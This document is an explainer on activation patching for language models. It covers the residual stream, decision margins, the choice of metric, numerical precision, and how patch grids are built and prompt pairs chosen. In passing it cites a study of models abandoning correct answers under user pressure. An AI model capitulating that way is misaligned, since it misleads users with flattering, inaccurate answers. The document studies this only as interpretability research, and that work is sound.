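# Activation patching grids: measuring how layers and token positions move a language model's decision margin

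## Layers, token positions and swapping an internal state

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states a language model's output depends on. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second answer moves towards the first. Repeating the copy at every layer and token position produces a table of effects called the patch grid. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers have to record and overwrite internal states, so published experiments mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

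### One prompt through the model

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" by predicting one token at a time from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for patching experiments, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, this example treats each word in the prompt as one token, so the prompt has five positions.

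The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

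Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds.

Attention moves information between positions. At the word "in", it takes a weighted mixture of information from the states at "The", "Eiffel", "Tower", "is" and "in" itself, and adds it to the state at "in". Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the state at "Eiffel" cannot reflect the fact that "Tower" comes next. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Any information about the landmark in the state at "in" must therefore have come through attention, at some layer,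 from the positions of the landmark's name.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model does this at every position, but the word that follows the prompt depends only on the final state at the last position, the one above "in". If the model has learned the fact, "Paris" gets a high logit there.

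### Recording a state and writing it into another run

A site is one layer at one token position, so five positions in an 80-layer model give 400 sites. Software can save the vector at every site while the model processes a prompt. A vector saved from one run can be used in another because the weights are the same in every run, the vectors at a given layer always have the same length, and later layers apply the same arithmetic to any vector they receive. For example, a researcher can stop the computation at layer 20, replace a vector with one saved from another prompt, and let the model continue. The remaining layers then compute from the new vector.

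Swapping the vector at a site also replaces everything that later layers can read from that site. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in a standard transformer, components at different layers and positions communicate only through the residual stream. Later layers may still get the original information from other positions, because attention in the earlier layers may already have copied it there.

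With two prompts, the experiment takes three runs. In the first, the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and favours "Paris", and the software saves its internal states. In the second, called the corrupted run although nothing is wrong with its prompt, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome". The third run repeats the second, except that at one chosen site the software replaces the Colosseum state with the saved Eiffel Tower state, and the layers above compute their outputs from the replacement. The researcher then compares the decision margin, which is the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits, with the margin in the second run. The tokens of the two prompts have to line up, which takes care when one landmark needs more tokens than the other.

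Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which limits what a patch can affect. Patching the state at layer 20 of "Tower" can change only later layers at "Tower", "is" and "in". Patching the opening "The" has no effect, because the prompts have not yet differed and both runs have identical states there. Patching the last position after the last layer fully restores the clean answer, because the logits depend only on that vector. These two results hold for any model of this kind, whatever it has learned about landmarks, so the informative cells are the ones in between.

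Lincroft and colleagues show one such cell, using a slightly longer Colosseum prompt that ends "in the city of". Without a patch, the model completes it with "Rome". After they copy in the layer-20 state from the word "Tower", the model completes it with "Paris". The logit lens, which passes a state straight through the unembedding to see which words it comes closest to, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the same state. A single prompt pair is only an illustration, but it shows that reading a state and testing its effect can give different answers. Lincroft and colleagues rightly take a shift towards "Paris" as proof that the state was sufficient for that answer in that context. They also take an unchanged output to mean that the information lay elsewhere, but this doesn't follow, because the answer may depend on two states together and a patch supplies only one.

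A positive result concerns the difference between the two prompts and nothing wider. Both prompts are in English, both name a landmark and both call for a place, so the parts of the model that handle those matters do the same work in both runs and leave no trace in the comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, turn this into a way of asking different questions of one prompt:

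| Prompt paired with "The Colosseum is in" | What the patch locates |
|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | processing of the landmark and recall of its location |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | where the model represents the language of the prompt |

Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would isolate a third kind of information: which attribute to recall. Ablation removes a state instead of replacing it, so experimenters can't choose which information to isolate. It disturbs everything the state contributed, and a drop in performance might come from losing information about the landmark, the language or the need for a place name next.

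### Probes and interventions

Before patching became common, researchers usually studied internal states with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's saved states to predict some property of the input, such as a word's syntactic category. If the classifier succeeds, the states contain information about that property. Barez and colleagues write that this work peaked in 2016–2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in model activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

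*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a toy network that takes three whole numbers and outputs their sum. The first of its three hidden units holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the third number, and the last holds the sum of all three. The output copies the last unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers the partial sum perfectly, so a researcher might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

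Patching shows that the network doesn't use the partial-sum unit to compute its answer, even though the probe was right about what the unit holds. The network outputs 6 on the input 1, 2, 3. On 4, 5, 6, the partial-sum unit holds 9. If we copy that 9 into the same unit during the first run, a network that used the partial sum would output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6. Copying over the value of the unit that holds the full sum changes the output to 15.

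Something similar happens in trained models. Geiger and colleagues took BERT, an early transformer, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then looked for the states that represent how the object nouns of the two sentences, together with their adjectives, relate (for example, how "odd idea" relates to "idea"). Probes found this relation at nearly every site they tried, even after a correction for how much a probe can learn regardless of what the states contain. Then they swapped states between 1,000 examples, a million ordered pairs, and counted a swap as a success only if the model's answer changed to the one their hypothesis predicted. Only a small number of sites passed this test, and the best was in the fourth layer, above an adjective in the first sentence. The contrast between probing and swapping also applies to decoder-only models, since it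 depends on what each method measures, but the location of the best site does not, because BERT's attention runs in both directions.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) had made the same complaint about probes in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, that a state may hold information by coincidence without the model using it. They also saw that neural networks are unusually well suited to causal work, because a researcher can run the same sentence through a model with and without any intervention and compare the two outcomes. Medical trials have to compare group averages, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

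Patching may put the model in a state unlike any that occurs in ordinary use. For example, no prompt produces an Eiffel Tower state at one position with Colosseum states around it. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that copying a state from a real, similar prompt tends to keep the model closer to its normal range than ablation does, which is a reason to prefer patching.

### Origins and names

Activation patching takes its logic from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in language models, mostly versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They treated the model's components as the intermediate variables. In their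 worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of about 22.4 per cent and with "he" at 3.1 per cent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. To measure how much of this shift passes through one component, they kept the nurse prompt, set that component to the value it takes on the man prompt, and measured the pronoun probabilities again. This is patching applied to single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) rather than to the whole state at a site. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on one of their datasets, patching 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them.

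At about the same time, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, also arrived at swapping states, but they started from an algorithm that a model might be following. They used interventions to check whether the model's internal states corresponded to the algorithm's variables. The 2021 paper with the toy network calls the swap an interchange intervention and builds a general method on it. This is a stricter test than checking whether the output changes, because the output has to change to the value that the algorithm predicts.

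Meng and colleagues contributed most to the layer-by-token picture, with a procedure they called causal tracing. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added enough random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to spoil the answer, rather than using a second prompt. They then restored one clean state at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the single state at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. A heatmap of the results by layer and token had two bright regions. They described the one in the last layers at the prompt's last token as unsurprising. The one in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name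 was new, and it made such heatmaps common in later papers.

Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have made little use of noise since Meng and colleagues' work, partly because the outcome is so sensitive to the noise's strength. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer with no state restored.

Because of these separate origins, the method has several names. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other terms for activation patching, though their meanings differ slightly. They advise against the term "causal tracing" because it can mean either the version with noise or any copying of clean states into a corrupted run. Papers also use different names for the pair of prompts, including source and destination, source and base, and source and target. From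 here on, "patching" means replacing the state at a site with the state recorded there in another run, whatever name the original paper used.

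## The decision margin as the quantity measured

In the landmark example, the decision margin was the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit. For any two answers A and B, it is

$$m = z_A - z_B$$

where $z$ is a logit at the position that predicts the answer. A positive margin means that the model prefers A, a negative margin means that it prefers B, and zero is a tie.

### From logits to odds

Softmax gives answer A the probability $p_A = e^{z_A}/Z$, where the normaliser $Z$ is the sum of $e^z$ over every token in the vocabulary. In logarithms, $\log p_A = z_A - \log Z$. The same $Z$ appears in the formula for B, because both logits come from the same position, so it cancels when we subtract:

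$$\log p_A - \log p_B = z_A - z_B = m$$

The margin is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B. A researcher gets the same number from logits or log-probabilities, and the scores of all the other tokens drop out. A's share of the probability that the two answers hold between them is

$$s = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) measured the decision margin of Gemma-2-9B-it, an open-weight model from Google, as the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3". Their prompts told the model to pick a number from 1 to 3 and maximise its points, and attached pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2. The margin averaged 1.25 with no intervention. Steering in one direction raised it to 2.188, and steering in the other lowered it to -0.313.

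| Margin | Odds of "2" against "3" | Share of the pair that goes to "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.49 to 1 | 77.7% |
| 2.188 | 8.92 to 1 | 89.9% |
| -0.313 | 0.73 to 1 | 42.2% |

These margins are averages over prompts, so each share is the value for a prompt with exactly the average margin. The average of the individual prompts' shares can differ, because the formula for $s$ is nonlinear.

Logit differences also suit the way a transformer builds its output. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) defines each logit as the inner product of the model's final state with a fixed output vector for that token. The margin is then the inner product of the final state with the difference between two output vectors, $u_A - u_B$. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, because the final state is a sum of everything the layers have added, each addition to the residual stream contributes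 additively to the margin, apart from the effect of the normalisation step that rescales the state before the unembedding.

### Several spellings, several options, whole replies

The simple formula assumes two answers of one token each, and many experiments don't fit that. A tokeniser may have separate tokens for "2", for "2" after a space and for "2" after a line break. If a patch only moved probability from one spelling to another, a margin based on a single spelling would show a change of preference where there was none. Bianco and Shiller avoid this by pooling the logits of all the single-token spellings with the log-sum-exp function:

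$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The log-sum-exp of the spellings' logits equals the logarithm of their total probability plus $\log Z$, so the normaliser still cancels and the margin compares all spellings of 2 with all spellings of 3. Averaging the logits wouldn't work, because a spelling with almost no probability could pull the average far down. *Beyond Patching* (2026) applies the same principle to probabilities. For prompts where any two-digit number above some threshold is correct, it adds up the probabilities of the numbers above the threshold and subtracts the total for the rest.

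Pooling is not always right when one side has several options. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave models multiple-choice questions in which the digits 1 to 4 select an answer and 5 consults an expert at a cost. They define the margin as

$$m = \log P(5) - \max_{1 \le j \le 4} \log P(j)$$

and count a positive value as a decision to consult. Suppose that 5 has a probability of 0.40 and the four answers have 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. This margin is +0.29, and a model that always outputs its most probable token will consult. Pooling the four answers would give -0.41, because together they hold 0.60. The pooled figure is the one to use for a model that samples its output, since such a model would answer for itself 60 per cent of the time.

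Using the maximum has a drawback in patching because the margin has a kink wherever the best rival changes. In the same example, a patch that lowers the logit of the leading answer by 2 raises the margin by only 0.69. After the first 0.69 of that drop, the second answer becomes the best rival, and lowering the first any further has no effect. Two equally strong patches can therefore have different effects on the margin, depending on how the answers ranked. A patch that swaps the logits of the first and second answers leaves the margin unchanged.

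*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) avoids the kink by comparing the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options. This measure credits components that help the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits. But the correct answer's logit can rise relative to the average while another option's logit is still higher, so the paper also checks whether the patch makes the correct answer the top option.

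When the answers are whole sentences, researchers compare the log-probabilities of complete replies. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, took 80 pairs of replies, one of which human annotators had preferred, and measured

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. He copied states from an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the untuned version and recorded the change. Here raw logits would be wrong. A reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and once two replies have diverged, the model predicts each next token from a different context with a different normaliser, so the normalisers no longer cancel.

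The sum is also on a different scale from a single-token margin. Chaudhury reports average effects of about 160 for one layer, which is not directly comparable to a single-token margin of 1.25. Spread over a 100-token reply, it would be 1.6 per token. Every extra token also lowers a reply's log-probability, so a long preferred reply starts at a disadvantage to a short rejected one. The study covers only 80 pairs and one pair of models, so it is more useful as an example of the measure than as evidence about its typical size. When two short answers share their opening tokens, it is simpler to include the shared tokens in the prompt and measure the ordinary margin at the first token that differs.

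### Probability, divergence and flipped decisions

Many papers report the probability of the right answer instead of the margin. If $M$ is the total probability of the two answers, then

$$p_A = M \times s, \qquad p_A - p_B = M \times \tanh(m/2)$$

so a change in probability can come from the preference between A and B, from the probability that the pair holds together, or from both. Consider a patch that raises both logits by 2. The margin stays at 1.25 and A's share at 77.7 per cent. If the pair held 10 per cent of all probability beforehand, it now holds 45 per cent, and the probability of A rises from 7.8 to 35 per cent. Anyone who looked only at $p_A$ would credit the patched site with a large part in the choice between A and B.

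Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the margin the logit difference. A main reason they give for preferring it is that it cancels effects shared by both candidate answers. Their example is an attention head that raises the logits of all names equally. In a task about which of two names comes next, this head helps the model produce a name but doesn't affect which one, and subtracting one name's logit from the other removes the head's contribution.

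In Bianco and Shiller's steering results, steering strength had a correlation of 0.938 with the share of "2" in the pair but only 0.198 with its probability in the full vocabulary. The weak second correlation suggests that $M$ changed as well as the share, with probability going to or coming from other tokens. Bianco and Shiller take the results to mean that steering mostly moved probability between "2" and "3", but if it had done only that, the full probability of "2" would have risen in step with its share.

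Probability also depends exponentially on logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A heatmap of probabilities therefore exaggerates effects where probability is most sensitive to the logits and understates the rest. Zhang and Nanda returned to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues had found their bright region at the subject's last token, and showed that this token's prominence depended partly on the measure. They patched MLP outputs and divided the total effect at the last token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With a second landmark as the corrupted prompt, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With random noise as the corruption, it was 1.74 by probability but 0.77 by logit difference, meaning the middle tokens had the larger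 effect.

Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that lower performance. GPT-2 small continues "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and in 2022 Wang and colleagues found two attention heads that make this answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of 0.027 or more. One of the two heads produced a fall of only 0.022, so probability missed it, while logit difference and KL divergence detected both. When they instead replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability dropped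 to 0.0005, and probability missed both heads while logit difference still found them. Logit difference can miss heads too. With the first kind of corruption, it found only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output.

KL divergence, the third measure in that comparison, adds up the differences between two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary. In patching, it shows how much closer a patch brings the output to that of the clean run. Researchers don't have to choose which answers to compare, which is useful when they don't know in advance what will change. However, KL divergence also includes shifts in punctuation or phrasing, along with changes in the decision.

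The rate of flipped decisions is the measure closest to behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share of predictions that a patch flips and the fractional fall in logit difference, and argues that the second better reflects how well a patch worked. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that several components usually contribute to an answer, but an all-or-nothing measure such as a count of flips gives no credit to those that fall short of the threshold and full credit to whichever one crosses it. They consider such measures more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

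Probabilities are still useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice answering, reports both logits and probabilities, partly because logit scales differ, which makes raw logit effects hard to compare across models. For a single model and a fixed pair of answers, the margin is the best main measure, with $M$ reported next to it.

### Checks on the readout

A margin exists for any two tokens, even if the model would never output either. The logits for "Paris" and "Rome" differ by some amount after a prompt about cookery, and a patch will change that amount. To avoid measuring irrelevant margins, You et al. count a measurement as valid only if the allowed digits hold at least 0.5 of the next-token probability, and they pass a condition only if at least 99 per cent of its trials are valid. The rule is sensible but fairly loose. Five digits that share 0.5 may have as little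 as 0.1 each, and a single other token could hold the remaining 0.5, in which case the model's reply would begin with that token. A safer test would also check that the preferred answer is the most probable token overall, including in the patched runs, because a patch can itself push probability onto other tokens.

A patch can also raise the margin by damaging the model. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that disrupts the model and flattens its output will lower that answer's score and so raise the margin. If the clean margin is +4 and the corrupted margin is -4, a patch that removes the model's preference between the answers brings the margin to 0. It appears to recover half of the gap, though it has added no information favouring the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately. If the wrong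 answer has lost probability and the right one has gained none, the patch only removed support for the wrong answer.

The margin often changes without changing the decision. A rise from 1.25 to 2.188 is a real effect, but a model that always picks the higher-scoring answer gives the same answer at both values. If the model samples instead, the rise reduces how often it chooses "3" over "2" from about 22 per cent to about 10 per cent. A change in margin is therefore evidence that a site affects the preference, but showing that decisions changed requires counting them. An average can also mislead, since the model may still prefer "2" on many prompts when the mean margin is -0.313.

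### Effects near the limits of precision

Most open-weight models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading one. Neighbouring values between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart. Logits between 8 and 16 can therefore change only in steps of 1/16, and logits between 16 and 32 only in steps of 1/8.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the margin unchanged in exact arithmetic but can change it in bfloat16. Logits of 20.05 and 20.00 both round to 20, which turns a small preference into a tie, whereas 0.05 and 0.00 remain distinct. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) finds this effect in training runs, where errors grew as the average logit became large relative to the spread among logits. Converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards can't recover a difference lost to rounding.

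Nearly all the margins that Bianco and Shiller report are multiples of 1/16, as they would be if logits between 8 and 16 were rounded to bfloat16. If rounding is the cause, their smallest reported effects, of 0.063, are a single rounding step. A single step is weak evidence, because a tiny change in a logit near a rounding boundary can produce one, and a larger change elsewhere may not.

Numerical error can also come from inside the model. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that two standard ways of computing attention agree to within 0.0001 in every logit in 32-bit arithmetic but not in bfloat16, so patched and unpatched runs should use the same code. The paper also reports that rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format moved the logits by up to about one unit, which is enough to overturn a lead of a fraction of a logit but not a lead of several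 logits.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that rounding errors change a model's output when the margin is small. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 mathematics problems in bfloat16 and in another 16-bit format, always taking the most probable token. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point where the outputs first differed. On problems where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9. Recomputing only the final multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, and only when the margin was tiny, raised the rate of identical outputs by 0 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model.

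Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had the same problem in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, which studies whether models abandon correct answers under pressure from a user. Their verdicts in bfloat16 matched those in 32-bit arithmetic only 88.4 per cent of the time, so they ran everything in 32-bit. Both studies used generated text, where a near-tie at any new token can resolve differently and change all the text after it. A typical patching experiment reads the margin at only one position, so these rates overstate the risk there.

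Patching a state with itself is a simple way to find the noise level. The true effect is zero, so any measured change in the margin is numerical error. You et al. included this control in their bfloat16 patching runs and took the unpatched margin from the same batch as the patched one.

### Margin and distance to a boundary

In work on classifiers, "margin" often means a geometric distance, namely how far an example lies from the boundary between two classes. The decision margin is a difference in scores, and the two are proportional only in a special case. At the final state $h$, after normalisation, the boundary between A and B is the flat surface where $(u_A - u_B) \cdot h = 0$, and the distance to it is

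$$d = \frac{|m|}{\lVert u_A - u_B \rVert}$$

A state with a margin of 1.25 is at a distance of 2.5 from a different answer if the difference between the two output vectors has length 0.5, and 0.625 if it has length 2. Equal margins for "Paris" against "Rome" and for "2" against "3" therefore don't mean that the two states are equally far from a different answer.

Before normalisation, the distance to the decision boundary can change with almost no change in the margin. Doubling every number in the last layer's state doubles that distance but leaves the margin almost unchanged, because normalisation scales the state back. At earlier layers, the state affects the margin only through all the layers that follow. The boundary there is generally curved, and it varies from prompt to prompt because its position depends on the states at the other token positions. A researcher cannot tell from an output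 margin of 1.25 how large a change at layer 20 would reverse the decision, and can find out only by making the change.

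## Building a patch grid

A patch grid repeats one measurement, the change in the decision margin after replacing a single state, at every layer and token position. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and lead the model to different answers.
2. Align the two prompts in each pair, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. Run the model on both prompts. Record both margins and save the clean run's state at every site.
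4. For each cell of the grid, run the corrupted prompt again, copy in the clean state at that one site and record the patched margin.
5. Convert each patched margin into a restoration score.
6. Average over the pairs, cell by cell, and plot the result with layers on one axis and positions on the other.

The score in step 5 is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

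Suppose the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is +3.0 in the clean run and -2.0 in the corrupted run, a gap of 5.0. Copying the clean layer-20 state of "Tower" into the corrupted run raises the margin to +1.5. This is a change of 3.5 out of 5.0, so the cell gets a restoration score of 0.7. For this pair, the preference changes from "Rome" to "Paris" at a score of 0.4, where the margin is zero. A negative score means the patch moved the margin further from its clean value, and a score above 1 means the patch moved the margin past its clean value.

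These steps copy clean states into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising copies corrupted states into the clean run, and its score is the drop from the clean margin divided by the same gap. The two directions test different things and often give different grids.

A grid needs one patched pass per cell, so the number of passes for each pair is the number of layers times the number of positions, plus the two initial runs. A 28-layer model and a 40-token prompt need 1,120 patched passes, and 200 such pairs need 224,000. The software can skip positions before the first difference between the prompts, because they must score zero. It can also start a pass with a patch at layer 20 from that layer, because the patch changes nothing below it.

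### Choosing the pairs

The corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts it, and the different partners for the Colosseum prompt showed this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with two corrupted prompts. One replaces "apple" with "ada", and the other replaces "a's" with "p's". Both change the right answer from 1 to 2, but the first pair shows where the model processes the word, while the second shows where it processes the letter to count.

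Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate these fine distinctions with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Starting the second sentence with "Mary" instead makes the answer "John", but it also changes the answer's position, from the name mentioned second to the name mentioned first. To change the name and keep its position, the corrupted prompt has to begin "Mary and John" and have Mary give the milk. A model might use either the name or its position, and only the second corrupted prompt separates the two.

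The choice of which tokens to corrupt affects which components a researcher finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in prompts like this, they detected only one of the three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost every combination of measure and corruption method. They recommend trying corruptions at several positions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts with narrow differences to explore, since these show what each component responds to, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a finished hypothesis.

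The type of corruption can also change which layers stand out, as recent evidence from robot-control models suggests. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They corrupted the instructions with synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, absent objects or an empty string. In GR00T N1.7, one of the two models, reversed directions had their largest effects in early layers, especially layers 3, 5 and 7. An empty instruction had the largest effect in the late layers. Researchers who built a grid from only one of these two corruptions would therefore reach different conclusions about where the model processes language, depending on which one they used.

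The model must also give different answers to the two prompts, or there is no gap to restore. GPT-2 XL was only 49.0 per cent accurate on the 145 pairs of factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda collected. Keeping only the pairs that a model answers correctly gives clearer grids, but the results then apply only to facts it gets right.

### Prompts of unequal length

The simplest way to align two prompts is to choose words with the same number of tokens. This is easy for first names, harder for landmarks, and impossible when the prompts differ by a whole sentence.

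Rana (2026) had this problem in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why models produce words they have been told to avoid. One prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer open-weight model, for a one-word answer, and the other added an instruction not to use a particular word. The extra sentence shifts everything after it, so Rana patched only the position that predicts the answer, which has the same role in both prompts. Patching the residual stream there at layers 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Early layers may still process the instruction at the positions Rana didn't patch, where later layers can read it.

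A researcher can keep more of the grid by grouping token positions by role. You et al. used three positions in their help-seeking prompts: the last token of the stated cost, the end of the terms for consulting the expert, and the last token of the prompt. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how much models rely on an analyst's claims, divides the whole prompt into seven regions, including the analyst's name, the description of the method and the claimed number. With 64 layers, this gives 448 cells regardless of prompt length, and researchers can average the results for each region over prompts with different wording.

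Grouping makes effects harder to interpret when a region contains several tokens. Replacing the states at all of them is a joint patch, so patching a 30-token region changes more states that could move the margin than patching a single output position does. A large effect shows that the region matters at that layer, but not that any single token in it does.

Copying a state between different positions can also introduce an error. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's initial vector, so a state copied from position 12 to position 15 carries the wrong position information. Many newer models encode position inside the attention calculation instead, which removes the most direct mismatch, although a copied state may still hold information about its original position.

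### Which vector to replace

So far the patch has replaced the whole residual stream at a site. A researcher can instead replace only what one layer's attention or MLP adds there. The residual stream at layer 20 contains everything that layers 1 to 20 have written at that position, so a high score means that useful information is present there by layer 20. A high score for the attention output at layer 20 means that attention in that layer adds something that affects the answer.

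Rana patched both the residual stream and individual layers' attention outputs. When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the residual stream after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 on average, and replacing it after layer 27 raised it by 0.38. Replacing one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. Layer 27 is the last layer, so the 0.38 is just the average difference between the two prompts, which any model would show there. The 0.24 at layer 26 is a real finding, and the attention effects are too small for any single layer's attention output at that position to account for it.

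Grids of MLP outputs have a similar complication in the early layers. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. A grid would show a bright band there whether the prompts were about landmarks, names or arithmetic.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the residual stream first, then smaller components such as attention heads and neurons, and finally using path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component. For example, if patching head A changes the answer and head B reads from A, the answer may depend on A only through B, or A may affect it directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them because A affects the output directly only in the second case.

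Patching smaller components, such as neurons, makes the grid much larger. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. An 80-layer model has only 81,920 residual-stream sites on a prompt of that length.

### Noise and swapped tokens

Meng and colleagues made their heatmaps by corrupting the subject of a prompt with random noise. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the result depended on that choice. Using the same model, GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in groups of five adjacent layers. They corrupted one set of runs by adding Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and the other by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.

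Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across group sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects, whether measured by probability or by the margin. The researchers do not conclude that noise always exaggerates the peaks, since swapped tokens gave sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, another model.

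Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the correct name gave it an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names reversed their roles but kept this pattern, while noise split the attention between them, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the earlier heads that control the copying. This recovered 1.04 times the gap between the clean and corrupted margins after a swap, but only 0.49 times the gap after noise. The noise had apparently damaged more than the information they wanted to remove.

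Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one small model. It still favours swapping tokens over adding noise. A swap also provides a known rival answer, such as "Rome", for computing the margin, whereas with noise the researcher has to choose one. Zhang and Nanda would use noise only when no suitable swap exists or the tokens won't line up.

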